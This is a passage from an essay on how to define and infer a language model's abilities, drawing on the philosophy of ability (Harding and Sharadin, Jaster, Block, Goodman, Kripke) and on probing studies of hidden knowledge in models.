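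*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also distinguishes ability from the outcome of one sample. It defines ability as a consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of test items that demand similar operations under similar conditions. A group can include sums from several published tests, and the questions in a single test can belong to different groups. On this definition, saying that a model can add two-digit numbers describes how it handles questions with a common structure, whichever test they come from.

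Kevin may also fail with many vases because the room is dark or because something distracts him, without having lost his skill. Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, separate competence, which a person carries from place to place, from performance, which varies with the surroundings. A definition of ability for models needs room for the same distinction, because performance changes a great deal with the wording of the prompt and the sampling rule. Harding and Sharadin therefore consider what they call the orthodox analysis:

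A model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably does X across the relevant questions.

They think most people who build and test models assume something like this. It allows for a bad room, since failing under one set of conditions is compatible with succeeding under another. It also deals with UNIFORM, which is no better at addition under one prompt than under any other. How far a tester may change the conditions is a separate difficulty.

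### Right answers to another task

Harding and Sharadin argue that reliable success is still not enough. Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add, because the model has followed an instruction to repeat a number that happens to be the sum. Kevin could be in the same position if he were sorting the vases by their condition and all the forgeries in the room happened to be the shabby ones. In another of their prompts, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and then for 23 + 34. A model that follows the instruction will be right about one time in eleven.

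The "output 57" prompt does not by itself refute the orthodox analysis. The analysis requires one set of background conditions to work across all the questions, and only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 57. A tester who used the prompt for every pair would find the model wrong more than 99% of the time. A real counterexample needs a prompt that changes with the question, such as "output 58" for 24 + 34. Harding and Sharadin allow this because they count any function from questions to inputs as a prompting strategy. One such function computes each sum and adds an instruction to output it. A model that can only copy will then be right every time, and the orthodox analysis will imply that it can add.

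Banning prompts that contain the answer would remove this example but not the general problem. A model that has memorised a published test also gives the right answers while doing something other than the task, even though its prompt doesn't contain them. The orthodox analysis has no way to tell success at X from success at something else that happens to coincide with X. This distinction applies only if it's possible to succeed at one and fail at the other. If Kevin's rule of thumb gave the right verdict on every vase there is, Harding and Sharadin would say that he can detect forgeries by using that rule.

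### Luck, and abilities in a situation

A system may do something once without having the ability to do it, though this can seem odd. The philosopher Peter Geach thought it a truism that "what a man does he can do". Anthony Kenny replied with the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and could not do it again. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, uses this example to argue that an ability is not a kind of possibility, because the player lacks the ability to hit the bull even though the hit was possible, since it happened.

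Both intuitions have some merit, because "can" has more than one use. Saying that Jian can hit a home run ascribes a general ability, while saying that Jian can hit one on the next pitch ascribes a specific ability, which depends on the occasion. Geach's truism is most plausible for specific abilities, and the darts player lacks the general ability. Harding and Sharadin intend their account mainly for general abilities, and suspect that people who say "it must be able to, it just did" have slipped into talking about the particular circumstances.

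Jaster explains the difference by asking which facts we hold fixed. If Fred has a broken arm, he can still do a handstand in the sense that he has the training, muscles and sense of balance, but he can't in the sense that also takes the arm into account. There are many intermediate abilities between these two, depending on how much of the present situation we include. We have a similar choice with a model whose developer has inserted an instruction forbidding arithmetic, since we can hold the instruction fixed or let it vary.

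An environment can also give someone a specific ability when they lack the general one. Harding and Sharadin imagine an auctioneer who employs Kevin to check only vases he has already seen with their labels. Kevin can do that job, although he couldn't check an unfamiliar vase.

Kenny has another argument against treating ability as possibility, which also applies to response distributions. If it is possible that A or B will happen, then A is possible or B is possible. Ability does not follow this rule. Someone who picks from a face-down pack of cards is able to pick a card that is either red or black, but is not able to pick a red card and is not able to pick a black one. A model told to give a random number from 50 to 60 gives a number in that range almost every time, but gives any particular one of the eleven only about 9% of the time. If ability requires a probability of, say, 0.9, then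 the model is able to give a number in the range but is not able to give 57, or any other particular number in it, at random.

Jaster concludes that ability is a matter of how often an agent would succeed:

An agent is able to do X if and only if she does X in a high enough share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do X.

She calls this share the modal success rate, and she distinguishes it from a track record, which covers only the attempts that someone actually made. The track record is evidence about the modal success rate, but the ability consists in the latter. What counts as "high enough" depends on the context. A darts player who hits the bull once in a hundred throws would not normally count as able to hit it, though Jaster allows that in some contexts she might. (Her chance of at least one hit in a hundred throws is again about 63%, so a conversation about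 the player's chances over a long evening could be one of them.)

A share also comes in degrees, unlike bare possibility. Jaster compares a weather forecaster who is right about 99% of weather patterns with one who is right about 55%. A correct forecast is possible for both, so we cannot use a theory that mentions only possibility to tell which forecaster is better.

For many tasks the quality of a success matters as well as its frequency, as it does with piano playing or with writing a summary. Jaster sketches a score that combines the two:

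SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

R is the share of situations in which the agent does the thing, A is the average quality of what she does, with failures counted as zero, and m and n are weights that depend on what we care about. Suppose one model produces a usable summary in 80% of cases with a quality of 0.5, and another in 50% of cases with a quality of 0.9. A is then 0.40 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, so the first is better on R alone and the second on A alone. With m and n both equal to 1, the first scores 1.20 and the second 0.95. Because A already includes the failures, any score that uses both terms counts reliability twice. This may not matter much, since Jaster offers the formula only as a toy model of how people weigh the two.

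The definition depends on what an agent intends, and whether language models intend anything is disputed. Jaster has another version for abilities that need no intention, such as the ability to smell or to take in a street sign without meaning to read it. This version replaces the intention with a trigger, such as an odour for smelling, and the behaviour counts as a success when it occurs in response to that trigger. For a language model, a question that asks for a sum is a natural trigger for giving the sum, so we can define the ability to add as a high enough share of right answers across the relevant questions, without deciding whether models have intentions.

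This version has a problem with refusals. The earlier model A rarely attempts to explain how to make a toxin but is usually right when it does. If every request counts as a trigger, its success rate is so low that this version counts it as unable to give the instructions. We could avoid that verdict by restricting the relevant situations to those in which the model doesn't refuse, but then we need some way to identify an attempt. The share also includes prompts that contain the answer unless we declare them irrelevant. So the verdict depends heavily on which situations count as relevant, and the share alone doesn't determine that.

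### What it would do if it tried

An older tradition defines ability by trying. G. E. Moore argued in 1912, in a discussion of free will, that to say someone could have acted otherwise is to say that she would have done so if she had so chosen. The general form is:

An agent is able to do X if and only if she would do X if she tried to.

Some versions of the analysis replace trying with choosing, intending or deciding. The analysis explains why someone who refuses to play the piano may still be able to, and it does not count things that merely happen to a person among her abilities. Critics object both that it is too strict and that it is too lenient, and Harding and Sharadin cite well-known objections from J. L. Austin (1956) and Keith Lehrer (1968).

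One objection is that people can have an ability and still fail when they try. Someone who tried to break a vase wrapped in thick bubble wrap would fail, but surely has the general ability to break vases. Philosophers generally trace this kind of example to Austin. The bubble wrap is a mask, like the packing around the glass in the previous section. The objection is strongest if the analysis concerns general abilities, since the person lacks the specific ability to break this vase here and now.

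Lehrer raises the opposite objection, that someone may be unable to do something because she can't try, even though she would succeed if she did try. Jaster describes a patient in a coma. If the patient intended to raise her arm, she would not be in a coma, and her arm would go up. So the conditional is true, but she can't raise her arm. Similarly, a cult member whose brainwashing prevents her from even forming the intention to leave would walk out if she intended to, but she is not able to leave.

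More recent philosophers say that an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries. This lets them treat the bubble wrap as a mask that leaves the disposition in place. But Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this view has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

Her own definition handles the coma differently. If we hold the coma fixed, there are no relevant situations in which the patient intends to raise her arm. The share of successes among them is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined and so not high enough. The definition therefore implies that an agent has an ability only if she has the intention in at least some relevant situations.

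### A conditional for models

Harding and Sharadin combine the conditional with the orthodox analysis. In slightly simplified form, their definition is:

A model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the relevant questions when its output is best explained as aimed at doing X.

They use "tries to do X" as shorthand for the clause about the best explanation, and they say their account doesn't depend on whether a model really tries. The clause is meant to exclude outputs that come from doing something else. When a user orders the model to output 57, the best explanation of the answer is that the model is repeating a number. The answer is therefore not an attempt at addition, and even if it is correct, it isn't evidence that the model can add.

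One way to decide what best explains an output is to test what else the explanation predicts. By this test, an output counts as an attempt at X if the model's output changes when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. For example, if a model is attempting addition when it answers "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus".

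| Prompt before the question "What is 23 + 34?" | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | An attempt to add? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57 becomes 58 | Stays 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever I ask | Stays 57 | Stays 57 | No |
| Output a random number between 50 and 60 | May change, but by chance | Usually changes | No |

A model can pass the test with wrong answers. One that answered 56 to the first question and 57 after the change, and gave the same answers when the questions were reworded, would count as trying to add and failing. The definition can therefore separate failed attempts from outputs that were never attempts. Researchers already rely on this distinction, often without defining it. Harding and Sharadin cite work on prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, in which the experimenters counted a case as a success if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at what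 they asked for.

The tester has to change the question in a way that changes the correct answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 doesn't do this, because the answer is still 57 and a model that gives it both times is right. The tester also has to compare types of response, not exact texts.

Chance is a bigger problem. The earlier model, which outputs 57 with probability 0.908 under pure sampling, would output 57 for both wordings only about 82% of the time if we drew one response for each. A strict tester would then reject nearly a fifth of its outputs as non-attempts. It seems better to draw several responses for each wording and compare how often each answer appears.

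The prompt that changes with the question needs even more care. If the tester replaces 23 with 24 and rebuilds the whole prompt, the instruction changes from "output 57" to "output 58", so a model that only copies will also change its answer and pass. The tester has to change the question while leaving the instruction alone, as Harding and Sharadin do in their own example. They say that, in general, the tester must find changes for which doing X and doing the alternative would lead to different outputs. That advice is sound, but the tester has to think of the alternative before following it.

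### The protocol on an example

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a protocol with five steps.

1. Decide what counts as a question about X and what counts as success, and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps for each.
3. Put every question to the model and record the output.
4. Apply a test for attempts, which the tester has registered in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
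5. Conclude that the model is able to do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain. If there is no such set, conclude that it is not able to.

For example, suppose a tester writes 200 two-digit addition questions and gives them to a model in three ways. The figures are invented.

| Background conditions | Correct out of 200 | Kept as attempts | Correct among those kept |
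| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 171 | 190 | 171 (90%) |
| An instruction not to do arithmetic | 9 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| An instruction to output the right answer | 200 | 0 | none to count |

Under the protocol, the tester discards all 200 outputs in the last row and judges the model's ability from the first row. If 90% counts as reliable, the model can add. A tester who followed the orthodox analysis could instead take the last row as proof of a perfect ability to add. In the middle row, the model mostly declines, but when it does try, it succeeds as often as it does without the instruction.

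The tester should decide what counts as an attempt before seeing the model's answers. Otherwise, the tester could dismiss each wrong answer as not a real attempt, and almost any model would count as able.

A tester cannot fully carry out the last step. Under the definition, what matters is whether at least one set of background conditions would produce reliable success, and a tester can try only a few. Finding one such set is enough to support a positive verdict, but a negative verdict assumes that none of the many untried sets would work better.

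### Models that never try

The definition has the form "if the model tries, it succeeds", and on the usual logical reading such a statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. A program that prints "hello" whatever it receives never tries to add, so the definition, read strictly, implies that it can add. It also implies that the program can translate Homer and prove theorems. UNIFORM never tries to add either, because it doesn't respond to the numbers, so it too counts as able to add, even though the requirement of reliability was meant to exclude it.

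Harding and Sharadin say that how reliable a model looks in the protocol's final step should depend on how many outputs the tester discarded on the way. The evidence is better the more questions the model tries to answer, and testers should be wary of claims about ability when it tries to answer only a very narrow range. In such cases, they suggest, it may be better to define success by what happens inside the model. This is good advice for a tester, who would find no attempts among the "hello" program's 200 outputs and would not credit it with any ability. But the advice concerns evidence, and under the definition itself the program can still add. The definition needs an extra clause, such as Jaster's requirement that the agent have the intention in some relevant situations.

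Harding and Sharadin discuss a version of this problem that arises in training against harmful responses. Developers often train a model on human preferences between its responses, and Harding and Sharadin think that this usually makes the model less likely to attempt something harmful without making its attempts any less competent. But if such training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get the model to try to produce hate speech, they think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. As in Lehrer's coma case, it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They are unsure that a conditional about so thin a notion of trying has a definite truth value in such a case.

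They mention that they could adopt an amendment from the philosophical literature, on which a model is able to do X if some action is practically available to it and, if it tried to perform that action, it would typically do X. They suggest that an action is available to a model in a context to the extent that the texts that carry it out have a high total probability there. This would deal with the perfectly trained model, which gives such texts almost no probability. It would deal with UNIFORM only if they also set a threshold, because UNIFORM gives every text a little probability. The definition would then require a minimum probability of making the attempt, which the conditional seemed to make unnecessary.

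The number of discarded outputs also matters because discarding outputs can hide a model's mistakes. Suppose a model gets sums of eight-digit numbers right with probability 0.30 and otherwise gives a wrong answer that varies from one response to the next. The tester asks each of 200 questions in two wordings, takes one response to each wording, and keeps the output only if the two answers agree. Wrong answers almost never agree, so about 18 questions survive (200 × 0.30 × 0.30), and the model is right on practically all of them. The model would then appear to succeed on nearly all its attempts, even though it gets 70% of its sums wrong, because the protocol counts inconsistent mistakes as non-attempts.

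A warning about discarded outputs would catch this case, since more than nine in ten were discarded. But the model that obeyed an instruction not to do arithmetic had even more of its outputs discarded, and it *could* add. The tester therefore can't rely on the count alone and has to read the discarded outputs, which are refusals if the model declined and wrong numbers if it tried and failed. Comparing several responses to each wording would also help, since a model that is right 30% of the time would give the right answer consistently more often than any one of its scattered wrong answers.

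### What the test for attempts cannot settle

Harding and Sharadin regard testing a model by changing its input as one way to apply their definition, and they concede that the test has three limits. One is that it uses only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish two abilities that would lead to the same outputs under all background conditions. They think many philosophically interesting abilities are like this. For example, a model that understands sentences and a model that is merely sensitive to which words tend to occur together might respond alike however the input is changed.

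The test is also rather coarse. It needs some changes that matter to the task and some that don't, but some tasks lack the second kind. The paper's example is translation, where almost any change to a sentence affects how it should be translated. Even when both kinds exist, it can be hard to tell how large a change has to be. For instance, if a model may have memorised a question, there is no rule for how much rewording makes it a new one.

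Harding and Sharadin also concede that several explanations may fit any finite set of outputs, and that behaviour alone may not show which is best. When we explain people's behaviour, we can rely on assumptions about how human minds work, but we cannot make all the same assumptions about a neural network. They therefore expect that testers will sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings and intervene on them. Even for addition, a complete answer to whether an output was an attempt may depend on what the network computed to produce it.

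Despite these limits, the test still works for most everyday purposes. It can distinguish addition from repeating a number the user supplied. When someone proposes an alternative explanation, the tester can look for an input on which the two explanations predict different outputs.

### Dispositions, capacities and internal states

The talk of trying relies on a simpler contrast, which Block draws between a disposition and a capacity. As a first approximation, he describes a disposition by a list of statements that if a certain input occurs, the system gives a certain output. For a capacity, the statements add a condition about the system's internal state, so that if the system is in a certain state *and* a certain input occurs, it gives a certain output. A system can therefore have a capacity that it is not disposed to use, because it is not in the required state.

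Block needs the distinction for cases such as paralysis. An intelligent person who is paralysed is not disposed to answer questions, but she keeps the capacity to answer them sensibly. The same holds for a machine programmed to believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest. The internal states can be non-mental, such as intact fuses in a simple machine.

How this applies to a language model depends on which system we mean. The core function's internal state can't vary while the context stays the same, unless a researcher alters the numbers that the network computes. A deployed product's state can vary even when the user types the same thing, because that state includes the developer's hidden instructions. If those instructions forbid arithmetic, the product is not disposed to answer 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. It may still have the capacity to do so, since it would give that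 answer if the instructions were absent.

The longer "if" must not cover every state we can imagine. Block warns against saying that a system has a capacity whenever it could do the thing if anything else were allowed to differ. In some possible world, surgeons have given Jimmy Carter a womb and he can bear children, but the actual Carter does not have that capacity. Similarly, some other set of weights in the same architecture could no doubt add eight-digit numbers perfectly, but that is no evidence about whether the weights we have can. Block admits that people who ascribe a capacity are usually quite vague about which internal and external conditions they have in mind.

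## Why an ability is inferred and not observed

Whether an ability consists in a high enough share of successes or in success whenever the model tries, it covers questions that nobody has asked. A tester has only the model's responses to the questions that somebody did ask. Crediting a model with an ability is therefore an inference, and the argument for this has four premises:

1. A claim that a model has an ability is partly a claim about what it would do in contexts that nobody has presented to it.
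2. A tester observes responses only in contexts that somebody has presented.
3. There are too many contexts to present them all.
4. The texts that the tester observes do not entail how the model would respond in the other contexts.

It follows that the tester infers the ability and does not observe it.

The first premise distinguishes an ability from a score. "The model got 171 of 200 sums right" stays true whatever the model does next, but "the model can add two-digit numbers" would be false if it went wrong on most of the remaining pairs. The second premise, if anything, understates the problem. Even in a context the tester presents, one response isn't enough to determine how probable that response was, since a model that answers "57" with probability 0.908 and one that does so with probability 0.05 can both produce "57". Sampling more responses narrows the range of plausible probabilities,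 which a confidence interval can express, but only for that context.

### More contexts than anyone can present

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^5) tokens. A 100-token prompt can have any of these tokens at each position, so there are (10^5)^100 = 10^500 such prompts. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms.

Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, which has no bearing on whether a model can add, but the relevant ones are still too many to test. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which make 8.1 × 10^15 ordered pairs. Testing every pair in a single wording, at a thousand pairs a second, would take about 257,000 years.

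Even large tests are tiny by comparison. For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) collected about 4.5 million responses from 13 models, at a cost of roughly $500 for each of the most advanced models. Those responses answered only 21,500 different questions about 2,150 facts, because they asked each model each question many times.

Some contexts would also be unethical to test. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a model may be able to produce a harmful chemical recipe yet never do so in any ethical test. They suggest testing harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate a material's strength without loading it until it fails catastrophically. They concede that the hard part is describing the harmless and dangerous tasks in the same terms.

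### Rules that agree on every case tried

The fourth premise relies on an old point about evidence, which Nelson Goodman illustrated in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain date, say the start of 2030, and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and every one is also grue. The two descriptions fit the record equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined in 2030.

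Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If someone has never added a number as large as 57, their past answers fit both plus and quus. But for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.

A tester could be in the same position with a language model. The 47 two-digit numbers below 57 form 2,209 ordered pairs. If a model gets all 2,209 sums right, its answers are what one would expect whether it adds or follows quus. The tester can rule out quus by asking for 68 + 57. But another rule might differ from addition only when one of the numbers is 83, or only when the prompt mentions a date in 2031. Infinitely many rules fit any finite record and disagree on cases outside it.

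Some of the rules are still more credible than others. Goodman accepted that emeralds are green and asked what entitles us to project "green" rather than "grue". A tester has good reasons to expect addition rather than quus. For instance, the training text is full of ordinary sums, and nothing about the architecture singles out 57. But these reasons come from outside the observed responses, so a conclusion that needs them is an inference, however safe.

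Less contrived breaks in a pattern do occur. Calderon and colleagues asked models about the same fact in two directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Of the facts that OpenAI's GPT-5 had evidently stored, it could recall 82.9% when asked in the direction of the original text and 74% when asked in reverse. A tester who asked only in the first direction would not have detected the difference.

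Kripke's imaginary sceptic goes further and argues that there is no fact about whether the person meant plus or quus. The person's dispositions can't settle the question, the sceptic says, because they are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. Claims of ability can avoid this dispute, because whether a model can add depends on how it would respond to 68 + 57, not on what it "means" by the plus sign. There is a fact about how it would respond whether or not anyone asks.

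### Treating the ability as the test result

An operationalist defines a property by the procedure for measuring it. Being able to add two-digit numbers might then mean scoring at least 90% on a particular set of 200 sums. Under that definition, the tester can observe the ability because the claim covers nothing outside the test, so the first premise is false.

Block criticises the same move when it is applied to the Turing test. In that test a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block objects that defining intelligence as passing the test makes the test infallible by stipulation. It would then be absurd to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for a reason other than a lack of intelligence.

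Testers of language models routinely ask whether a score is misleading and whether a test is a good one. When GPT-4's score on a coding test fell because the model had begun to format its code differently, people could say that the score was misleading. An operationalist would have to say that GPT-4 had lost the ability and would regain it once somebody fixed the marking program. An operationalist also could not ask whether a test is a good one. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing Kevin, the would-be judge of Ming vases, on vases from the Yuan dynasty. His results would be evidence about his ability to judge Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar. If each test defined its own ability, the results could not be evidence of any ability beyond the test itself.

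Block considers a repair that identifies intelligence with a disposition to pass the test, so that a failure may be misleading and a pass may be an accident. He then defines conversational intelligence as a disposition to respond sensibly to a sequence of verbal stimuli, "whatever they may be". The last phrase keeps the definition from depending on anyone's skill at thinking up questions. But it also restores the first premise, because the system now has to be disposed to respond sensibly to everything the judge might have typed but didn't. (Block thinks intelligence also depends on how the system processes information, so even this disposition is not enough.)

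A more cautious operationalist could keep the definition and admit that it picks out a narrow property. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a benchmark score is equivalent to the underlying disposition only if that disposition concerns exactly the mix of questions in the benchmark, an assumption they say people rarely defend. The assumption fails for someone who buys a model to check invoices, because they will ask it questions other than those 200 sums.

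### Abilities with a finite number of cases

Some abilities cover so few cases that a tester can try them all. For example, there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a tester asking one question a second could have a model add every pair in two and a quarter hours. Suppose the tester uses a single wording and greedy decoding, and the model gets every sum right. If "this model can add two-digit numbers" means only that it answers these 8,100 prompts correctly under greedy decoding, the tester has observed everything the claim covers. The third premise is false in this case, so the argument does not apply.

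Inference is needed again once the claim covers a little more. If a model answers each of the 8,100 questions once under pure sampling, each response is a single draw from a different distribution. A model that gets each sum right with probability 0.9999 would produce a perfect record only about 44% of the time, so a perfect record and a record with one mistake could easily come from the same model.

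No test can cover every way of asking a model to add two numbers. A tester could try all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers in a hundred wordings, which makes only 810,000 prompts, but there would always be other wordings. A user may write the numbers as words, put them in a story about apples, or ask for the sum after forty pages of conversation about something else. Even within a single wording, the test results would look the same if the model had stored the 8,100 answers in a table, so people who take "can add" to rule that out need further evidence.

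### What the weights settle

Someone who has the weights can make a better objection. The weights, tokenizer and sampling rule together determine the probability of every response in every context, including contexts nobody will ever present. For example, the probability of each response to 68 + 57 follows from them before the model is first run on it, and only the random draw remains open.

This is right, so the fourth premise is only about texts. Two networks that give different probabilities for 68 + 57 can have produced identical texts so far, but if they share an architecture, they can't have identical weights. Someone who has the weights therefore doesn't face the problem that plus and quus pose for someone who has only a record of answers.

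Someone who has a model's weights still has to work out what follows from them. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows whether White can, even though every player knows the rules. Weights are similar, except that some of their consequences are very easy to work out.

| What the holder wants | How to get it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
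| Probability of one text in one context | Multiply the probabilities of its tokens | Exact |
| Probability of a few listed texts in one context | Add the probabilities of those texts | Exact |
| Probability of "answers 57" in one context | Add the probabilities of all the texts that give 57 | Bounds or an estimate |
| Share of right answers over all ways of asking for a sum | Do the same in every context and average | An estimate |

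Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example of adding probabilities over listed texts. A model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Both phrases express the same assessment of the patient, so the assessment has a probability of 0.60. Rewording the patient record might change the two figures to 0.20 and 0.40. "Immediate escalation" would then be the more likely phrase, but the probability of the assessment would still be 0.60. In a real model the total might change too, so someone has to check it.

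Summing gets harder when the texts are long and varied. In the earlier invented example, 80% of the texts begin with "57" and another 12% begin with "The". From the first token alone, the holder can tell that the probability of answering 57 is between 0.80 and 0.92. To narrow that range, the holder has to sample texts that begin with "The".

Averaging over contexts raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The holder can compute an exact probability for each sum of two eight-digit numbers, but computing them all at a thousand a second would take the same 257,000 years. So the holder, like an outsider, chooses some pairs and infers the rest, though without the extra uncertainty that comes from seeing single draws.

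A mathematical proof could remove the need to survey every context. If somebody proved from the weights that a network must give the right sum for every pair of eight-digit numbers, no untried case would remain in doubt. This would still be an inference, but a deductive one, and it would require understanding what billions of unlabelled numbers do together. The weights settle whether a model has an ability, which text alone does not, but it is difficult to survey the contexts and interpret the numbers.

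### Knowledge that a probe can read

Perhaps the holder could interpret the numbers well enough to see an ability directly. As Harding and Sharadin suggest, a tester could then define success by what happens inside the model, such as whether the network represents some property of the question.

Researchers usually look inside a network with a probe. As the network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained to predict something from hidden states, such as whether an answer is correct.

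*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to investigate whether models know more facts than they express. It measures a model's knowledge of a question by using the model to score candidate answers. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher, so it is 1 if every right answer outscores every wrong one. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states ranks answers better, by a significant margin, than any score based on its token probabilities.

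They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and one by greedy decoding, and had another language model mark the answers. They added the reference answer if the model had not produced it. They then scored the answers in four ways. Three scores used token probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The fourth came from a linear probe trained on other questions.

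One question for Gemma was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | near 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | near 0 | 0.002 |
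| Volvo Buses | Yes | near 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability of generating an answer ranks the right one higher in three of these pairs, so knowledge by that measure is 0.375, while the probe ranks the right one higher in all eight.

The probe outperformed the other three scores for every model and every kind of question. Its average relative advantage over the best of them was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when the experimenters also required that the model had generated no other version of the right answer and that the reference answer had a probability below 0.01.

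The hidden states contained information about the right answer, but it is less clear that the model was able to answer, because somebody had to supply "Volvo Buses" before the probe could pick it out. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right on average, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score got 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates would have raised the figure to 32.0%, so most of the improvement depended on somebody else proposing the answer. Gekhman and colleagues' results are good evidence that the model and the probe together can tell right answers from wrong ones, but weaker evidence that the model can answer the questions under some other background conditions.

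### How much of the gap needs internal access

The definition of hidden knowledge requires comparing the probe with *every* possible score based on token probabilities, but the experimenters tried only three, so a better score might narrow the gap. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for one in a different task. They gave small models some premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the rest each differed from a valid conclusion by a single change in meaning.

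A model with 0.6 billion weights answered YES for all 1,200 arguments. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, and anyone who read only its answers would have concluded that it could not tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. But when one valid and one invalid conclusion were picked at random, a probe trained on arguments with other logical structures gave the valid one a higher score 96.4% of the time.

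Villuri and colleagues then subtracted the model's output score for NO from its score for YES, without using a probe or hidden states. The difference was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 88.7% of the time. However, the model answers YES whenever the difference is above zero, and it was above zero for every conclusion, valid or invalid. When the experimenters replaced the cut-off of zero with one fitted on other arguments, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly because it shifted the differences so that about half fell below zero.

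For these tasks, most of the information the probe could read was already in the output scores, and an ordinary change of prompt revealed it. The probe's remaining advantage shrank from 7.6 percentage points in the smallest model to 0.8 in one with 8 billion weights. Some of the information the probe read was also unrelated to logic. A probe that saw the conclusion without the premises still ranked 81.7% of pairs correctly, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. When the altered conclusion was a grammatical sentence made of the same words with their roles swapped, that probe's accuracy fell to 59.2%, compared with 91.5% for the probe that also saw the premises.

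The 40% gap in *Inside-Out* probably wasn't also caused by a misplaced cut-off, because Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question with one another, and moving a cut-off doesn't change a ranking. One of their scores, the probability of saying "True", is closely related to the difference that Villuri and colleagues used, but it can bunch up near 1. In the Volvo example, "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" both got 0.980, and a difference of raw scores might have separated them. Villuri and colleagues did not rerun the factual test, so we don't know how much of the 40% gap would remain.

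### Other contexts that bring the answer out

Researchers can also look for unexpressed knowledge using only text, by changing the context. Calderon and colleagues say that a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce the fact in at least one context like those it was trained on. To test this, they gave the model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the answer. They say that a model *knows* the fact if it can answer all four of their questions about it, two in each direction. A model can easily meet one definition without the other, because the first requires success in at least one context and the second requires success in every context of a certain kind.

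The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. These models still failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11% to 12% when they could first generate some reasoning. Failures were more common for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might elicit knowledge that seems accessible only from inside a model.

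*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that suggestion. The researchers used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights, and drew up to 100 answers to each factual question. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they had not given in 100 attempts without it. Some of the benefit did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When the researchers replaced it with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

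These results also count against inferring inability from a long run of failures. A hundred wrong answers in one context are strong evidence that the right answer is improbable in that context, but they do not entail anything about how the model would answer the same question when some reasoning comes first.

### Information that a network does not use

Finding information in a hidden state does not show that the network uses it. Suppose a hidden state stores the two numbers in an addition question, 23 in one entry and 34 in another. A linear probe that gives each entry a weight of 1 will output 57. It will be right for every pair, even if the network has not added anything, because the probe itself adds the numbers.

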